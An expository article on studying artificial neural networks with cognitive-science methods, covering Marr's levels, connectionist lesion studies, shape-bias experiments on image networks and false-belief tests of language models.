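# Studying artificial neural networks with the methods of cognitive science, and where those methods stop working

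## What cognitive science explains and what a neural network is

Cognitive science is the study of the mind as a system that takes in information, transforms it and uses it to act. It draws on psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, and for most of its roughly seventy years, researchers had only human and animal minds to study. An artificial neural network (a network, for short) is a system of connected numerical units whose connection strengths are set by training on data. Networks now hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, often by procedures that their builders cannot describe, so researchers have begun to study them with the methods of cognitive science. Cognitive scientists might explain a rat's left turn by a map of the maze in its brain, or a child's misjudgment of a sentence by a rule she has not yet learned. Which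 of the explanations developed for biological minds also work for trained networks?

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that to understand an information-processing system, we have to explain it at three levels. His example was a cash register.

The computational level covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr argued that only addition meets all of these expectations, and one can see this without opening the machine.

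An explanation at the algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it performs on them. It might use decimal digits, adding the rightmost column first and carrying, or it might use binary digits. Decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary notation does the opposite. An explanation at the implementation level describes the physical machinery. Cogs, transistors or a child with a pencil can all carry out the decimal procedure. Because the levels constrain one another only loosely, a good account of one can be compatible with many different accounts of the others.

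Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models, which are networks that predict text. The computational level concerns the training objective, the algorithmic level the representations and procedures that the network has acquired, and the implementation level its units and connections. People choose a network's training objective and can state it exactly, whereas nobody wrote down the problems that our ancestors' brains evolved to solve. Engineers also understand the implementation level, including both the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications that runs on it, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Yet researchers have been unable to predict many of the abilities that appeared after training from the objective, data and design together. The procedures at the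 algorithmic level are encoded in billions of numbers that an automatic process tuned, with no record of what any of them is for.

### Capacities, functions and mechanisms

Marr's levels sort explanations by their subject matter. Philosophers of science have also asked what makes something an explanation. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000) that psychology mainly needs to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or planning. Psychologists also discover many effects, which are regular patterns in behaviour. In the McGurk effect, for instance, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to form. Citing the effect doesn't explain why someone heard that consonant, because it only restates the observation in general terms. People can also predict something accurately without being able to explain it, as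 sailors did with tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

Cummins explains a capacity through functional analysis, which splits it into simpler capacities and shows that exercising these in the right order amounts to exercising the whole. On an assembly line, for example, no worker can build a car, but each can do one easy task, and the tasks are organised so that together they produce a car. Each simple capacity belongs to an identifiable station. Cummins warned that functions commonly match parts in this way in artefacts but often don't elsewhere, so a correct functional analysis may not show which part of a system performs each function.

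He also described two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in school, multiplying digit by digit and summing the partial products. The other adds a number to itself repeatedly. They give identical answers, but the second machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the first machine's time depends roughly on the number of digits in the multiplier. These times are a side effect that nobody would build a theory just to explain, but they are the best outside evidence of which procedure a machine is using. They can still mislead. Cummins imagined another machine that uses the schoolbook method, separately computes how long repeated addition would have taken, and delays its answer to match.

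A mechanistic explanation describes what happens inside a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the example of one nerve cell signalling to another. The first cell releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors, which changes the voltage of the second cell. A mechanism differs from a heap because its parts are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a pile of sand, which weighs the same after two grains are swapped, and a clock, which can't be expected to keep time after two of its parts are swapped.

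Asking for the mechanism behind an ability can mean asking how it developed or how it works now, and the two questions are easily confused when the subject is a network. For example, we can ask how children come to remember episodes from their lives, or how an adult remembers an episode, which might be explained in terms of encoding, storage and retrieval, each of which divides further. For a network, the first question is about its training and the second is about what its parts do now. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the usual target of research on the second question as a "circuit", a subset of the network that is causally responsible for its behaviour on some task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such circuits and work out what they compute.

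How functional analysis relates to mechanism is still disputed. Much of cognitive science consists of flow charts of mental operations, with little detail about the parts of the brain that perform them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question how much the quality of such a chart depends on how well it fits the brain.

### Competence and performance

All these explanations assume that the system has the capacity being explained, which researchers usually have to infer from behaviour. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the observed behaviour. Performance is fallible evidence of competence, since a student may do well on a test by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly.

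Chomsky treated competence as a kind of knowledge, but a network may not know anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, therefore define performance and competence without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Applying this definition requires deciding which conditions count as ideal. An animal may fail the mirror test, in which it has to notice a mark on its own body, because it does not care about the mark. A pupil who cannot do a sum in her head may be able to do it on paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists conditions that can lower a language model's performance, including the format of the question, the length of the text and restrictions on the form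 of the answer.

The distinction between performance and competence is a reason to be careful when comparing people and machines. Machines often fail in ways no human would, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* examines when such a failure reflects a deep difference in underlying capacity and when it is only superficial.

### Vehicle and content

Many explanations in cognitive science say that a system did something because of how it represented its situation. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. The physical or numerical state itself is called the vehicle, and what it represents is called the content. The decimal numeral 37, the binary numeral 100101 and the Roman numeral XXXVII are three vehicles with the same content. A representation can be wrong only because it has content. If a cash register shows 73 when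 the goods cost 37, the pattern of lit segments has no fault in itself, and the display is wrong only because it stands for the price.

In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing across many nerve cells, and in a network, a pattern of numbers. Researchers can record either pattern, but they need a further argument to establish its content, because content depends on grounding, which is whatever connects the pattern to the thing it is about.

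### How a network works

Each unit in a neural network receives numbers over its connections, multiplies each number by that connection's strength, called its weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed rule, called an activation function, to the sum. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights 0.5 and −0.2. The sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. A common rule keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit puts out 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the output zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. These outputs, called activations, change with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

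During training, a loss function measures how badly the network does on an example, and an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss. No programmer chooses the individual weights. After millions or billions of these steps, the network does the task well. According to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024), McCulloch and Pitts described networks of idealised neurons in 1943 and Rosenblatt built a version with trainable weights in 1958, but networks with many layers became practical only from the mid-2000s, with better training techniques, more data and faster computers.

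Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the pieces need not mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then assigns each token a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts it from layer to layer using the surrounding text. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a process called attention adjusts each token's vector by adding a weighted blend of information from other tokens. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

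At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. To write a whole passage, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

A network is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text and computer code, often trillions of words. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers train the network on examples of good replies, then on people's rankings of its answers.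 For so-called reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they reply, developers also reward correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Many current systems also handle images and sound, after converting them into tokens.

Millière and Buckner warn that pretraining a language model to predict tokens doesn't mean that it only predicts tokens. Post-training adds other objectives, and an objective shapes a system without fully describing what the system learns to do.

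### Models of minds and objects of study

Cognitive scientists study neural networks for two purposes, and the same experiment can serve both. The first is to model the human mind or brain. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko proposes damaging selected circuits in language models and comparing the results with the speech of patients who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. Her aim is to learn about people. The second purpose is to understand the network itself, as one might study an unfamiliar animal.

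Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, shows that researchers can use the same result to study either a model or people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rated it more probable that a woman called Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to make the same error. One researcher may conclude that GPT-3 reasons badly about probability, while another may ask whether people could pick up the error from patterns in language. Ong adds a third practice, in which researchers draw conclusions about people by having a model stand in for survey respondents.

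When a network serves as a model of the mind, its successes are stronger evidence than its failures. If a network learns some piece of grammar from text alone, then that grammar can be learned from text, but little follows from a failure about what human learners need, because a later network may succeed. A model of the mind is also useful only if it resembles the mind in the relevant respect. A network studied for its own sake does not need to resemble the mind, and the question about borrowed explanations belongs to this second kind of research.

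### How networks differ from organisms as subjects

An experimenter who has a network's weights can read every activation exactly, change any of them and observe the effects, which no neuroscientist has ever been able to do with a brain. However, Ku and colleagues note that the companies behind many leading systems do not release their weights or training data, so outsiders can study only the systems' behaviour.

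Researchers can also copy a network exactly and rerun it. Taking a test slightly changes a person, but a network with fixed weights, started afresh, carries nothing over from the last trial, so researchers can test identical copies on a thousand versions of one question. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so their answers vary, but an experimenter with access can fix the random choices or read the probabilities directly. Commercial systems undermine this advantage too. Ong points out that companies regularly update their models and may withdraw the old versions, which can make a published result impossible to repeat.

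A language model has no body to feed or protect, and no ancestors whose survival depended on telling food from poison. Human subjects all have both, so psychologists rarely mention them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that inferences in human experiments rely on background assumptions about how people typically operate, and that there is no prior reason to expect those assumptions to hold for language models.

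A language model learns mostly from text and code that people wrote, whereas a child learns to speak by hearing speech around the people and things it refers to. The model is also trained on several orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. Its training data includes psychology publications, which contain standard tests and their correct answers.

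## How the methods passed from psychology and neuroscience to machine learning

Psychologists were analysing neural networks, and deliberately damaging them, decades before language models existed. In the 1980s many of them took up connectionism, which explains human thinking with networks of simple units. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, its proponents wanted to replace the formal rules and sentence-like mental symbols of earlier theories. They built networks as models of people, but had to find out what a network had learned before they could use it as a model.

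### Clusters and lesions in early networks

In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using 80 hidden units between the input and the output. The researchers averaged the hidden activity for each pairing of a letter with a sound, then used a statistical technique called cluster analysis to group the most similar patterns. Vowels fell into one large group and consonants into another. NETtalk's target outputs already described each sound by how the mouth makes it, which makes this grouping less surprising.

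Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network received simple sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word. Elman gave each of the 29 words an arbitrary code, so the codes for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash". When he clustered the network's hidden activity, nouns separated from verbs, and living things from objects. He had generated the sentences from templates that used these categories, but the network could learn those categories only from word order.

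Neuropsychologists learn about the healthy mind from what goes wrong after brain damage, and connectionists could imitate that damage by removing units or connections from a network. In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe a reading disorder in which patients replace words with others related in meaning, reading RIVER as "ocean". Nearly all of these patients also confuse words that look alike, such as SCANDAL and "sandals". To explain both kinds of error, theorists who divided reading into separate components had to assume several injuries, and could only suggest that these occurred together because the injured parts lay near each other in the brain.

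Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered a simpler account in 1991. They trained a network to turn a word's spelling into features of its meaning, then damaged it, and it made both kinds of error. Its connections ran in loops, so its activity kept changing until it settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Training had created an attractor for each word's meaning. An attractor draws in nearby patterns, as a valley collects the rain that falls on its slopes. Words that look alike, such as CAT and COT, start from similar patterns, so training has to set the boundaries between attractors so that each word reaches its own meaning. Damage moves these boundaries, so a single lesion can cause both errors: a word may settle into the meaning of one that looks similar, or into a neighbouring meaning.

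Plaut and Shallice admitted that nobody really understood why the simulation had worked. They varied the network's design and training, and traced the symptoms to four properties, including the attractors and an assumption that concrete words have richer meanings than abstract ones. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* extends the account to people without brain damage, who make both kinds of error when words are hard to see. The undamaged network also makes both when its input is degraded.

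Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one. A theory of reading has to state which features of the system produce which features of the behaviour. Someone who trains a network to read has made another system that reads, and may understand it no better than they understand human readers. McCloskey suggested treating networks like animal models, such as monkeys used to study human colour vision. Experimenters can do things to a monkey that they can't do to people, and what they learn may help them build a theory.

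Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, imagined a historian who trains a network on the conditions before past uprisings. The network correctly outputs whether each government fell, but its hidden units correspond to nothing in history or politics, so the historian still can't explain why revolutions happen. Defenders of connectionism held that the theory lay in general principles, not in any one network. Seidenberg (1993) set out this option in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, had already credited the connectionist framework with unifying findings that seemed to contradict each other. The dyslexia research gives these defenders some support, although Plaut and Shallice had to run a second round of experiments on the network before they could state any principles.

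### A test for toddlers, applied to image networks

These arguments concerned what networks could reveal about people. By the 2010s engineers were relying on much larger networks that they did not understand, and some researchers turned to psychology to help explain the networks themselves.

One early experiment came from research on how children learn words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out in 1960 that if someone says an unknown word as a rabbit runs past, the word might mean rabbit, animal, white thing or this particular rabbit. To explain how children still learn words quickly, psychologists proposed that children have biases that rule out most of the possible meanings. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an object with a made-up name, then asked which other objects shared the name. From about the age of two, children tend to choose objects of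 the same shape over objects of the same colour, size or texture, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a version of the test to Inception, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each trial used three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork (the probe), a black tuning fork (the shape match) and a silver guitar capo (the colour match). The researchers recorded the network's last-layer activations for each picture and gave the probe the label of whichever match had activations closer to the probe's. The shape bias is the proportion of trials on which the probe received the shape match's label, so 0.5 means no bias. Inception's shape bias was 0.68 on 50 sets of photographs, supplied by Smith, of objects from earlier psychology experiments, and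 0.97 on 30 sets from the web.

Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies classified ordinary photographs almost equally well, but their shape bias on Smith's pictures varied, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They concluded that networks with identical designs can arrive at qualitatively different solutions. This is a strong conclusion to draw from 50 trials, where 0.05 amounts to two or three answers, but the test did measure something that accuracy scores did not capture.

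A year later, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, seemed to find the opposite. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, scan an image with small filters, and Inception is one of them. The researchers used an algorithm called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 familiar categories. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16. They scored people and networks alike:

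shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The scores exclude answers that matched neither category. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

To find out whether the network's design or its training was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for identifying the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the design did not prevent a network from using shape, but ordinary photographs had not required it. Networks that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right answer among their top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones.

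### Why the results seem to disagree

Ritter and colleagues set shape against colour, and Geirhos and colleagues set it against texture. A network could easily favour shape over colour but texture over shape. Ritter and colleagues also compared activations for unfamiliar objects, while Geirhos and colleagues recorded which familiar category a network chose. Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the whole picture, including the background.

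In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) returned to the procedure used with children, which presents a probe and two possible matches. When texture covered the whole image, ResNet-50's activations favoured the shape match on only 2% of trials. As the researchers faded the background to white, every network favoured the shape match more often. ResNet-50 ended slightly above chance, and several others reached 70 to 80%.

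However, a ResNet-50 with random weights also had a strong shape bias. The matching shapes were in the same position, so shared pixels alone may have made the activations similar. When the researchers used novel shapes and placed them at random positions, the untrained network scored at chance. ResNet-50 and two other trained networks still scored higher than their untrained counterparts, although some networks were biased towards texture when the shapes were large. Pixel overlap is not a problem when psychologists test two-year-olds, because a child recognises a toy wherever it lies on the table.

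Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, abandoned tests that put cues in conflict. They argue that a cue may determine the network's answer in such a test because it is conspicuous, even if the network hardly depends on it in ordinary photographs. They instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how accurate networks and 20 people remained. Smoothing the image suppressed texture. Cutting it into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces suppressed global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. CLIP, in the last column, is a network trained on images together with their captions.

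| Information suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97 | 83 | 94 | 96 |
| Local shape | 76 | 28 | 62 | 76 |
| Texture | 98 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| Colour | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 |

Breaking up local shape harmed the basic ResNet-50 far more than removing texture did, so Burgert and colleagues reject the texture hypothesis. The dispute is partly over what "texture" means, since Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Shuffling also creates false edges, which could hurt a network apart from the loss of shape. Both experiments suggest that the older networks depended on small-scale detail more than people do. The table also shows that better training narrows the gap and CLIP almost closes it, which counts against any fixed bias in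 image networks generally.

The original test has other faults. Tartaglini and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues both point out that its 16 icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that masking the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as retraining on stylized images. The retrained networks may have partly learned to ignore backgrounds.

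Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard for anyone to recognise. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet category, they named the shape correctly on only 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. The shape-bias ratio doesn't reflect these failures, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues propose replacing the ratio with separate scores for sensitivity to each cue, but it remains in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, applies it to networks whose training imitates the development of human eyesight.

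### Why the borrowing spread

Ritter and colleagues called their approach "artificial cognitive psychology", but other names caught on better. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a science of "machine behaviour", modelled partly on the study of animals, in which researchers would observe AI systems where people use them. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff gave the name "machine psychology" to running psychological experiments on language models, such as tests of whether a model can keep track of someone's false beliefs.

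Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the field's recent history with that of psychology. Behaviourism, the dominant school of psychology in the 1950s, explained what people do by stimuli and responses, without reference to mental states. It could not account for language learning or working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and the processes that act on them. Davies and Khakzar argue that most research on deep learning still makes the behaviourist assumption, and that mechanistic interpretability could bring about a similar revolution. Methods that identify which parts of an input affected an output are behaviourist in their view, because they don't explain what happens in between.

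The parallel is loose, since connectionists were already examining hidden units in the 1980s and many researchers today study only behaviour because companies keep the weights private. Ong observes that this secrecy makes even the behaviour hard to interpret. When asked for a sad story in the first person, GPT tended to give it a happy ending, and outsiders couldn't tell whether this tendency came from its training text or whether developers had trained it in.

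Machine learning also had trouble with its own way of measuring progress, comparing scores on standard sets of questions called benchmarks. Millière notes that models soon reach top scores on new benchmarks, sometimes because the questions have leaked into their training data. He recommends controlled experiments with new materials, which psychologists know how to design.

The methods also reached machine learning through researchers who changed fields. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, an essay by a cognitive scientist who moved into AI research, argues that training in experimental design is more useful there than any particular discovery about the brain. It describes work by the writer's colleague Stephanie Chan, whose doctorate was in computational neuroscience, on how language models learn from examples in their input.

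Biological vocabulary came along with the methods. Engineers already called units neurons, and interpretability researchers now look for circuits. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Safety researchers train networks to have a known fault and call them "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in laboratories. McCloskey had wanted to use networks this way to study people, whereas safety researchers use them to study other, more capable networks.

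Psychology's record is a reason for caution. When a large collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments in 2015, only 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result. Research on language models also has reliability problems. Ong points out that reversing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, and that researchers have no shared conventions for wording instructions. He also doubts that a model's answers to a personality questionnaire predict its other behavior, a question psychologists have long had to ask about questionnaires for people.

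Machine learning can also borrow remedies from psychology. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* recommends mixed models, a statistical method that psychologists use when each person answers many questions. One person's answers are not independent of one another, and neither are a thousand answers from one language model to variants of the same question. Treating those answers as if they came from a thousand separate subjects will make the result look far more certain than it is.

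## Behavioural experiments on language models

A good statistical analysis shows how precisely an experimenter has measured a score, but whether the score is evidence of an ability depends on the design of the test.

A researcher first chooses a construct, the psychological property she wants to measure, such as an understanding of other people's beliefs. She builds a task that requires this property and adds control tasks that look similar but have a different correct answer, so that no simple trick will succeed on both. Then she runs the tasks and infers from the pattern of scores whether the subject has the property. That inference is sound only if the test has construct validity, the degree to which it measures the intended property.

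A high average score is weak evidence of a general ability if the successes are all of one kind. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, imagines a machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, yet the failure suggests that it has memorised answers, since a general method of multiplying would also work on larger numbers. But a person who fails to work out 213 × 261 in her head may still know the method. Most disputes about language models' abilities are about whether a model that fails lacks a general method, like the machine, or has one but didn't apply it successfully, like the person.

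The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes using a model as a tool, describing its behaviour in psychological terms, having it stand in for people, and treating it as a model of human thought. A researcher who uses a model to label texts need only show that its labels match those of human coders. One who attributes a psychological property to it has to show that the results hold when the test is reworded and agree with other tests of the same property. Comparing its scores with people's also requires showing that the test measures the same thing in both.

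### Using errors to infer a process

Several procedures can often produce the same correct answers, as Cummins's two multiplying machines did. Errors can be more informative, because different procedures make different mistakes.

To see a green square beside a red circle, a visual system has to register which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People solve it by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly for that, they sometimes combine the features wrongly and report a red square.

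Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for the same errors in models that take in images and text. In a visual search task, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to decide whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were always right, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they scored about 90% with five objects and much less as the number grew. People show the same contrast when they have to answer quickly.

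Only the second version requires shape as well as colour, though, so poor recognition of shapes in a crowded picture might explain part of the difference. Another task avoids this problem. The models had to list every object in a scene, which always required both colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that loses track of which colour goes with which shape may report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets.

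The models also counted accurately up to about five objects, which is close to the limit for people estimating a number at a glance, and got sharply worse beyond that. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape and worst when all the objects were identical, as the researchers would expect if similar objects interfere with one another.

Errors of this kind can look like failures of reasoning. Campbell and colleagues gave the models visual analogies that required them to find the pair of objects related in the same way as a first pair, for example by having the same shape but different colours. When the researchers showed each pair in a separate image, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% at naming all the features and from 91% to 99% on the analogies. Gemini named every feature correctly in both versions but solved only 56% and 60% of the analogies, so its errors probably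 were failures of reasoning.

Campbell and colleagues also conclude from these errors that the models have compositional representations, which reuse the same code for red in every red object. A system with a separate code for every combination, such as one for red squares and another for green squares, would have no separate colour and shape features to mix up. They could not look inside these commercial models to check. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) examined the internal workings of similar models and traced binding errors to failures in a mechanism that tracks objects by their position.

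The models' failures only partly resemble people's. People make binding errors when they can't examine objects one at a time, but the models failed search and counting tasks even when instructed to describe each object before answering. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), vision-language models remain markedly worse at binding than the brain, especially in cluttered scenes.

### False-belief tests

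Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs, because a child can answer a question about a true belief by describing the facts. In the unexpected transfer test, from 1983, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the character will look for it. In the unexpected contents test, from 1987, a container holds something other than what its label indicates, and the child has to say what a newcomer will think is inside.

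Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 language models 20 new tasks of each type. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". The models had to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another in which, with the bag still closed, she phones a friend to say what she has found. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate, respectively.

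A model could get the second answer right by repeating the label. Each task therefore had three control stories in which Sam's belief is true because she has looked inside, the label is accurate, or a cousin has told her what the bag contains. Kosinski also swapped the two foods in the false-belief story and its three controls. This made eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it completed all 16 correctly. A model that picked one of the two foods at random would solve the task on average once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts.

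GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score to the performance of six-year-olds in past studies, though the comparison is rough because those children had not taken these 16-part tasks. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language, because text is full of characters who believe different things.

The controls greatly lowered the scores. In Kosinski's first version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which lacked them, the January 2022 edition of GPT-3 solved 70% of the tasks. With the controls, an edition released ten months later solved 20%.

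Ullman responded to the first version by altering its stories in ways that should change the answer for anyone who understands beliefs. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it is full of chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is still in the basket.

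Even an extra space could affect a model's answer. Ullman originally reported that the transparent bag also misled GPT-3.5 about which food Sam loves eating, then found an extra space in the prompt. Without it, the model favoured the right answer. GPT-4 also had trouble with some alterations. Lin cites a version of the transfer story in which placing the object on a box instead of in it reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 97.5% to 0%.

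Such failures count against a model only if people find the altered stories easy, and Ullman gave no data from people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) collected some in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 again did badly on the altered stories, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. Nobody would conclude that adults lack a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues suggest that both people and models may have stuck to a familiar script or overlooked a physical detail, such as the box being transparent.

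Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024, *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*) added the missing inferences to the story one at a time to find out which step goes wrong. In the story, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers used 14 such stories and collected 20 answers to each version from each model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%.

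| What the story included | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27 |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56 |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |

Keller and Eisenmann attribute these results to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The second row counts against this interpretation, because spelling out the physical fact made no difference. GPT-4 improved when told that the woman looked, but it did well only when also told that she recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues regard the step from looking at something to recognising it as arguably part of theory of mind.

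Pi and colleagues' most successful addition nearly gives the answer away, because it describes what the woman knows, which the model was supposed to work out. But the label was in every version, so the addition's success does show that GPT-4 was doing more than repeating the label. They conclude that the models go beyond pattern matching but lack a robust, human-like theory of mind.

### Newer models and different tests

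Later studies have changed the tests as well as the models. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed false-belief performance over the course of training. They used Olmo2 and Pythia, two families of open models whose developers have published copies saved at many stages. In each of 192 passages, someone moves an object from a start location to an end location, and another character either sees this happen or misses it. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two locations as the next word:

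log₂(P(start) / P(end))

If the start location is four times as probable, the value is 2. The correct value is positive if the character missed the move, and zero or negative if she saw it.

The Pythia models, which had much less training, scored at chance at every size. By the end of the main stage of pretraining, only the two largest Olmo2 models scored above chance on false beliefs, and only when the last sentence described where the character "thinks" the object is. When it described where she looks, they did worse than chance, although post-training later improved the largest model. The word "thinks" also pushed the models towards the false-belief answer when the character had seen the object being moved and her belief was true, so a model can score higher on the false-belief passages because of the verb.

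Rivière and colleagues also tested the models on the character who had moved the object and therefore knew where it was. The largest Olmo2 model's answers still varied with what the other character knew. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models keep a separate record of what each character believes.

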